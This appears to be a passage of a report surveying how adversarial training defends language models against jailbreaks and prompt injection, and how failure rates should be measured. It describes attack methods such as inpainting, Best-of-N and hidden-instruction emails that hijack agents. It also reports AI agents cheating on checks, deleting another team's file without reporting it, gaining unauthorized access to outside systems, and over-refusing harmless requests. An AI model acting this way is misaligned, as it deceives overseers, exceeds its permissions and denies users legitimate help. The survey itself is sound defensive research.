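| Text search, SecPO | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 46.3% |

The test with fixed attacks is a poor way to judge embedding search. Its templates resemble those in the fixed training text, and the model that scored 1.8% on it failed at least 84% of the time against the adaptive attacks. Text search with DPO also looks slightly worse than fixed text on this test, at 2.3%, but it cut the success rate of Genetic attacks from 89.1% to 29.2%. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the embedding-trained models did against adaptive attacks, so those models might have been more robust than they appeared. The loss of general ability is stronger evidence against embedding search, because text search avoided that loss.

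Text search still takes a lot of computation, requiring 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for this 8-billion-parameter model. But developers can reuse the injections it finds on other models, which they can't readily do with perturbations of one model's embeddings. Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on the injections they had found for Llama, without any new search. Genetic attacks then succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text.

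## Which language-model training holds up against novel attacks?

In tests so far, the language models that held up best had trained on widely varied prompts and on a damaging perturbation of each one. Hu and colleagues showed this in February 2026 with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which combines the two. Models they trained with only one of the two had large gaps in their defenses. However, the attack that most clearly separates DAT from earlier methods comes from the same source as DAT's training prompts, so its advantage against novel attacks is less certain.

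### Coverage error and search error

The loss that developers see during adversarial training can be much lower than the worst-case loss over everything people might write. Let $\ell^*$ be the loss at the true worst perturbation of a prompt, and $\hat\ell$ the loss at the worst perturbation the search finds. With $q$ for the prompts people might write and $D$ for the training set, the gap splits into two errors:

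$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*]-\mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*]-\mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*]}_{\text{coverage error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*]-\mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell]}_{\text{search error}}$$

Suppose the search finds an average loss of 0.4 on the training prompts, where the true worst-case average is 0.5, and the worst-case average over all prompts is 2.0. The search error is 0.1 and the coverage error is 1.5, so even a perfect search would close only a sixteenth of the total gap of 1.6. CAT, which perturbs embeddings, and LAT, which perturbs deeper activations, reduce the search error. DAT also tries to reduce the coverage error.

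### Writing prompts to fit harmful answers

Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily produce a prompt to fit a given answer. A *diffusion language model* can fill in missing text anywhere. Hu and colleagues give one such model, LLaDA, a harmful answer and have it fill in the prompt, a technique called *inpainting*. The resulting prompts are more varied than those from older attacks, and more likely to work on other models once they work on one.

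For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they were about to train, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses. They then trained the model on these 1,600 prompts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid\tilde y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)}\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_u}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

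Here $\tilde y$ is a harmful answer, $y$ is a refusal and $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts. The outer average covers more ways of asking for the same thing. The inner maximum is CAT's search over the embeddings $E(x)$, but with practically no limit on distance. Only the number of steps, 20 for Llama-3-8B, limits the search. The last term keeps the model close to its original behavior in ordinary conversations $D_u$.

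Hu and colleagues prove that generated prompts can replace real ones if the two are similar enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, the worst-case losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limit is 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, it is 10, which is the loss's whole range and so guarantees nothing. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is small but don't measure it. The theorem also concerns prompts that occur naturally, and an attacker isn't restricted to those.

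### What each ingredient contributes

The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a separate collection. *Best-of-N* makes 1,000 copies of a request, randomly scrambling words, changing capitals and altering characters. "Direct" samples 1,000 responses to the plain request. "Any" is the share of requests that at least one attack broke. The last column is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered. *Circuit breakers* disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. MixAT perturbs the embeddings of reworded requests during training, and this version also trained on GCG suffixes.

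| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
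| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training on generated prompts alone cut inpainting's success rate from 98% to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. CAT stopped Best-of-N completely but left inpainting's success rate at 88%. An attacker who could try every attack would succeed on 88% of requests under either method, compared with 36% under DAT. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the same attacker would succeed on 93% of requests under CAT, 75% under MixAT and 18% under DAT.

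Raising the number of training prompts per request from one to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, with little change in over-refusal. The choice of prompts also mattered. Inpainting succeeded on 22% of requests against a model trained on the 16 most effective of each 1,000 prompts, and on 61% against a model trained on the 16 least effective. Training on those 16 therefore gave less protection than training on a single effective prompt per request.

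Selecting those prompts is already a search for bad cases. Training on generated prompts alone averages over roughly the worst 1.6% of samples, much as CVaR does, except that the developers select those samples only once, using the original model. The comparison is therefore between a search across whole prompts and a search in the space around each prompt, rather than between a pure volume objective and a worst-case one. In this comparison, each search misses failures that the other catches.

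DAT didn't reduce Llama's general knowledge: its MMLU score was 63.9%, compared with 63.8% before. But the model answered 46.4% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 66.0%. CAT had the same drawback. On Qwen, the share of these requests answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%. Developers can tune DAT so that the model answers almost as many harmless requests as the original, but its resistance to inpainting then falls to about the level of earlier methods.

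### An attack that resembles the training data

The inpainting attack creates prompts by the same method used to create DAT's training prompts. The test takes its harmful requests from a different collection, so DAT has trained on this kind of attack but not on these particular prompts. Only one other method in the table, training on generated prompts alone, also trains on this kind of attack, so the test that decides the ranking favors DAT over the rest.

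Apart from inpainting, none of the four other attacks succeeds more than 15% of the time against any of the adversarially trained models (CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT). The share of requests broken by at least one of these four attacks must lie between their highest success rate and the sum of their success rates, which gives 4% to 10% for MixAT, 8% to 18% for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 15% to 25% for LAT. So DAT has no clear lead on these attacks, although MixAT had the advantage of training on GCG.

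DAT's success against inpainting may come partly from learning the generator's style. The model trained on the 16 least effective prompts still resisted inpainting on 39% of requests, while CAT did so on 12%. Those prompts mostly failed to draw harmful answers even from the undefended model, so they seem unlikely to be examples of dangerous gaps. But the extra variety might have helped in other ways, and the models' over-refusal rates may not match exactly.

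Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with the past-tense and translation attacks that had defeated earlier training, but they test neither. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested translation and six other attacks that DAT hadn't trained on. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 100. On Llama-3-8B, responses to translated requests scored 10.0 with the original model, 4.2 with LAT and 4.1 with DAT. DAT and LAT differed by at most 1.2 points on every attack on that model. Against TAP, which explores many rewordings of a request, DAT beat LAT by about five points on both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. DAT also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than LAT on all three models.

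### Perturbing reworded requests

*MixAT* had compared similar ingredients in 2025, mostly against attacks that were absent from training. Its training prompts are rewordings that use 40 persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of a request $x$, MixAT's threat set is

$$\big\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\big\}$$

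The search thus starts from a reworded request and perturbs its embeddings, which takes it further from the original wording. Half of the training batches use rewordings and half use plain requests, with perturbations in both. A simpler variant also keeps the two in separate batches but perturbs only the plain requests.

The next table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 40 requests. "Any" also counts plain requests, an attack called AutoDAN and rewordings of the kind used in training.

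| Training | PAIR | TAP | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | Any | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 70.0% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewordings only | 22.5% | 15.0% | 40.0% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, in separate batches | 25.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

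Training on reworded requests helped against PAIR and TAP, which also reword the request, but not against GCG's suffixes. CAT helped against GCG and human-written jailbreaks but not against PAIR or TAP. Combining the two methods protected against all four attacks. This is better evidence of protection against novel attacks than DAT's result on inpainting, because none of the four appeared in training, although PAIR and TAP resemble the rewordings that did.

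PAIR succeeded on ten requests when the two kinds of training were alternated, but on only one when the rewordings were perturbed instead. The overall improvement from 37.5% to 25% is only five requests and could be chance. The share of harmless requests answered can be compared only within each study, because the original Llama-3-8B scores 98% on the test here and 66% on the same test in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

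MixAT is also cheap. Training Llama-3-8B took an hour and 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, at an estimated cost of about $8. Adding GCG suffixes lowered the share of requests that any attack broke to 15%, but raised the cost to about $64. However, the attacks need to be updated as the model changes during training. Generating them all in advance, using the original model, raised the share of requests that any attack broke from 25% to 52.5%. DAT also picks its prompts in advance and updates only their perturbations, so it might benefit from new prompts during training.

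Hu and colleagues tested the version of MixAT with GCG suffixes. It had looked robust against several unseen attacks, but inpainting succeeded on 77% of requests. DAT could do just as badly against an attack not included in its own tests.

### Giving harder examples more weight

Most adversarial training for language models averages the loss over examples after the search, so a few examples that still go badly wrong can have little influence. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, from May 2026, introduces WARDEN, which gives those examples more weight. It keeps the perturbations from an existing method and replaces the average loss with

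$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\gamma+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\ln\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

The number $\gamma$ limits how far the weights can be from equal, and $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. Each example's weight is proportional to $\exp(\ell/(\lambda+\kappa))$. Suppose one example has a loss of 2 and three have a loss of zero. The hard example gets 29% of the weight when $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10, close to an equal share of 25%, and 71% when $\lambda+\kappa$ is 1. Like CVaR, this loss lies between the mean and the maximum.

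WARDEN helped most when the original method left many failures. CAPO, the version of CAT without ordinary conversations, left Mistral-7B with an average attack success rate of 44% across plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. WARDEN lowered this to 21%, and the model still answered 95% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN lowered the success rate from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

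For Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, one version of WARDEN cut the average attack success rate from 6.3% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%. Another version lowered the attack success rate only to 4.5%, and the model still answered every harmless request.

Too much weight on hard examples also reduced robustness. On Mistral, the attack success rate was lowest with $\gamma$ around 0.1 and rose at larger values. How $\lambda$ was chosen mattered even more. Solving for the best $\lambda$ at each step gave the 21% success rate, while using one fixed value gave 54%, which was worse than equal weights.

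The WARDEN paper acknowledges that giving more weight to hard examples from known attacks may not protect against very different attacks. Its tests also covered only 40 requests and did not include inpainting or persuasive rewordings.

### Searching for more varied failures

In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed a different change to latent adversarial training (LAT). Targeted LAT aims for one particular harmful answer, so it may keep finding similar failures. Their method searches for many perturbations with different effects and doesn't need harmful answers as targets.

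The program starts with 512 random directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ in the activations of an early layer. It adds each direction to the activations at every token of a batch of harmful requests, then measures the average change $c_k$ in a deeper layer. The search adjusts the directions to maximize

$$\big\|\,[c_1,\dots,c_K]\,\big\|_*$$

This quantity, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. For two changes of length 1, the norm is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. On harmful requests, the optimized directions made the model comply directly, play a role, write code or switch languages. The outer loop then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep answering harmless ones.

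The next table gives average harmfulness scores, where lower is safer. CodeChameleon encrypts a request and presents it as a coding task. The other six attacks include GCG, TAP and translation. "Refused" is the share of borderline but harmless requests that the model declined.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, six attacks | Llama-3-8B, CodeChameleon | Llama-3-8B, refused | Qwen2.5-7B, six attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, CodeChameleon | Qwen2.5-7B, refused |
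|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.6 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 30.5 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 8.6 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| DAT | 4.2 | 19.0 | 27.4% | 6.9 | 19.4 | 15.4% |
| Target-free LAT | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

Targeted LAT and DAT barely helped against CodeChameleon, while target-free training more than halved the attack's score on both models. On Llama, target-free training had only a small advantage against the other attacks. The training data included other harmless requests from the collection used to measure over-refusal, so the models may refuse unfamiliar harmless requests more often than measured. Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't test inpainting, and an average score can be low even if a few responses are very harmful.

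They also tested whether variety caused the improvement. Refusal training without perturbations protected Qwen least, and targeted LAT protected it somewhat more. Training on the 64 least similar directions worked as well as training on all 512. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions. That is plausible, but they didn't try 64 similar directions, which would have helped show whether the benefit came from variety or from having many directions instead of one.

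Dabas and colleagues seek variety in tactics instead of activations. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, combines tactics from known jailbreaks in many ways, and they report strong protection against unseen jailbreaks.

Some evidence suggests that training on varied attacks isn't always necessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken. After training on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% after training on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Perhaps the model could already recognize the disguised requests and needed only a stronger tendency to refuse them. But the defense could still have a serious weakness to one kind of attack despite the high average.

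### What happened to circuit breakers

Circuit breakers offered a way to avoid predicting attacks at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that however an attacker words a request, the model must pass through certain internal states to write the harmful answer. They run harmful text through the original model and the model being trained, and compare the activations $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_\theta$:

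$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h_{\text{orig}}^\top h_\theta}{\|h_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|h_\theta\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\|h_{\text{orig}}-h_\theta\|$$

The first loss is 1 if the model's activations on harmful text point the same way as they did before training, and zero once they are at right angles to the old ones, so training moves the model away from the states that produced harmful text. The second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations and refusals unchanged. Training averages both losses over fixed collections of text and does not search for the worst input, so it is closer to a volume objective over harmful outputs than to adversarial training.

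In the first results, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of plain requests and nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. The training had used none of these attacks. Circuit breakers also seemed to avoid over-refusal, but the 67.2% in Hu and colleagues' table is misleading because the training data included the harmless requests used to test for over-refusal.

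Later attacks succeeded much more often. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of requests and inpainting on 92%. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, a newly trained attack model succeeded 73% of the time against circuit breakers, and 57% of the time when its attacks were transferred to a LAT-trained model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

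## When is a low average rate enough?

A low average failure rate is enough when people use a model in ordinary ways and can repair the damage from any one failure. It offers much less protection when an attacker can choose the wording and keep trying, or when a single failure does permanent harm. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, developers should expect some failures to remain, so they have to decide for which uses those failures are acceptable.

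### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance $p$ of causing a failure, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that $n$ attempts all end safely is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) \;=\; 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | ≈100% | ≈100% |
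| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | ≈100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a million attempts, a developer needs a failure rate of about one in 100 million, which is too low to check by ordinary random sampling.

Model A fails on 1% of the phrasings of every request, while Model B fails on every phrasing of 2% of requests. A's advantage quickly disappears as each request is tried in more phrasings. With two random phrasings of each request, A fails at least once on 1.99% of requests and B on 2%. With 100, A fails at least once on about 63% and B still on 2%.

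If a million people instead each make one harmful request, at least one failure is practically certain with either model, so the expected number of failures, $np$, is a more informative comparison. It is 10,000 for A and 20,000 for B, so a developer who can tolerate individual failures should prefer A.

### When attempts are not independent

Putting B's average rate of 2% into the formula gives an 87% chance of failure after 100 attempts. This is wrong for every request, because B always fails on some requests and never fails on the others. Whenever some requests are riskier than others, using the average rate in the formula overestimates how many requests will fail at least once.

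Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 14 scenarios where an agent operates a computer. The attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning in five of 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any scenario, the chance of all five occurring in the same one would be about one in 38,000. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 twice, in different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower average rate, 0.07% compared with 0.18%, but was vulnerable in more scenarios. The numbers are too small to show which model is safer.

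The formula can also give too low a figure. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, and anyone who finds a working attack can reuse it. Anthropic describes an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes and hijacks every agent that summarizes it, a case where the thousand attempts largely succeed or fail together.

Failures can also spread from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company with many connected agents might therefore see little cheating for a long time and then a lot at once.

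### Low stakes and high stakes

Average performance is enough when the stakes are low, according to *Low stakes alignment* by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. A situation is low-stakes if any small group of decisions matters little, so that people care only about a system's average behavior over a long period. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

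When a low average rate is enough, developers can train on the decisions that arise, without having to anticipate difficult ones. If users start making a new kind of request, the model may handle it badly for a while, but retraining corrects the problem before the losses become large. This approach also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources, since either could prevent the correction.

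Christiano states the goal as a limit on the total loss compared with a well-aligned model. Let $\rho$ be the most damage that one decision can do, $d$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The loss should be at most on the order of

$$\rho\, d\,\sqrt{T}$$

The average loss per decision is then on the order of $\rho d/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks tenfold when the number of decisions, $T$, grows a hundredfold. The limit is useful only if $\rho d$, the most damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a wrong answer costs at most $10 and retraining takes effect after 10,000 answers, $\rho d$ is $100,000. If one answer could cause a war, even frequent retraining wouldn't make the limit useful.

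The mathematical guarantee holds for simple (convex) losses. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but can't prove it. The argument also depends on a training objective that measures harm correctly. He warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

Detecting a failure may not be enough to correct it either. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

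In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do so much damage that good average performance can't make up for it. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem, one that is harder to define precisely.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

The AI safety organization Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for the high-stakes problem, an experiment Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while doing the ordinary task well. It assumes that people can recognize a catastrophe during training but that checking every output afterward is impractical.

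"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used a story in which someone gets hurt as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it seemed to add an injury. The system failed when the classifier let an injury through.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled story excerpts, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

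- Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to recognize.
- GPT-3 reworded those examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

The resulting 18,910 attack examples replaced an equal number of ordinary ones, so any improvement didn't come from having more data.

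Adversarial training about doubled the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But 26 minutes is a small obstacle for an attacker who needs only one success. The training included attacks made with and without the tool, so these times don't measure protection against a new kind of attack. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with different strategies, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries.

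The test on ordinary data did not reveal the improvement. Among about 100,000 new excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. That average rate is low, but not low enough for high-stakes reliability, because at two misses per 100,000 excerpts, another 100,000 would have an 86% chance of including at least one miss.

To get so few misses, the researchers made the filter very strict, and it rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This barely affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could propose another sentence. An assistant that has to answer a particular question can't replace a wrongly rejected answer so easily.

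### How developers and testers report failures in 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A company that runs 10,000 tasks like those in the test should expect cheating in about 80 with Astra and 800 with Neon.

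An average can't show whether the cheating is confined to a few tasks. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 0.8% of runs on every task, or in 20% of runs on one of 25 tasks and never on the others. In the first case, someone who ran a single task 100 times would have a 55% chance of seeing the model cheat at least once. In the second, they would be almost certain to see it if they ran the task on which the model cheats, and would never see it on any other.

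*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that runs each variant of a scenario five times. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, five runs would miss it about 95% of the time. The score also gives no extra weight to serious cases, such as a run in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

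Other testers report whether cheating happened at all. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Such a finding proves that models cheat, but it is a poor way to compare them, because even a model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 460 runs.

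Average rates also vary with the test and the auditor. Earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs.

For deliberate attacks, developers can report the chance that an attacker succeeds within $k$ attempts. Anthropic gives these figures for a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections. The last column uses the independence formula to predict the 15-attempt result from the one-attempt result.

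| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Rounding could explain the difference between the last two columns for Fable 5.1, but not for the other models. Their failures are probably more common in some scenarios than in others, which makes the formula's predictions too high.

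These figures cover an attacker who tries up to 15 injections from a fixed collection, and are weak evidence about one who makes thousands of attempts or invents a new attack. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The "filter" checks for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

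| Attacker and defense | Fable 5.1, attempts | Fable 5.1, scenarios | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | 9.26% | 31 | 2.68% | 27 |
| Original Shade, with filter | 2.05% | 18 | 0.39% | 11 |
| Stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with filter | 12.80% | 36 | 18.21% | 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the filter cut Fable 5.1's average failure rate by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. It would make the system much harder to break for an attacker with a single attempt, but barely harder for one with 200.

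The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of the two models. Opus 5 had the lower failure rate against the original Shade but the higher rate against its successor. These rates cover Anthropic's whole system, which passes some requests to an older model for safety reasons. All the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 tests went through that older model.

### Should developers accept a small remaining risk?

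Removing the last few failures can do more harm than leaving them. Suppose a service answers a million questions, gets 10 of them badly wrong, and pays $100 to correct each mistake. A stricter model that prevented all 10 mistakes but refused 1% of questions would save $1,000 and leave 10,000 questions unanswered. Over-refusal on this scale is realistic, given how adversarial training affected Llama-3-8B.

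Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic points out that Shade trains on the same scenarios it attacks and gets many attempts, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. Developers can also add other defenses. In 110 web-browsing scenarios with 10 attempts each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with Anthropic's strongest ones. But if some scenarios are harder to attack than others, testing 110 without a success only lets us conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2.7% of similar scenarios are vulnerable to such attacks.

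Most agent failures that users report seem to be repairable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports, which a language model sorted by severity. About 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, but 121 (3.4%) described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about serious failures than minor ones.

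Accepting the risk is hardest to justify when the harm is permanent or an attacker can seek out the weakness. A rate measured against one attacker may greatly underestimate the rate against another, as Opus 5's rise from 2.68% to 90.93% shows. Minor failures may also signal worse ones, a concern quoted in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

Averaging over many harmless uses can hide a high rate in one dangerous setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases, found in a search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. That is less than one in 100 million, but all four occurred in cybersecurity tests mistakenly connected to the internet. In a separate AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Claude Mythos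 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Developers can use different standards for different harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Developers can also make some mistakes less harmful without changing the model. If an agent's deletions go to a recycle bin for 30 days, an occasional wrong deletion is only an inconvenience. But nobody can take back working instructions for a weapon once a model has given them to someone.
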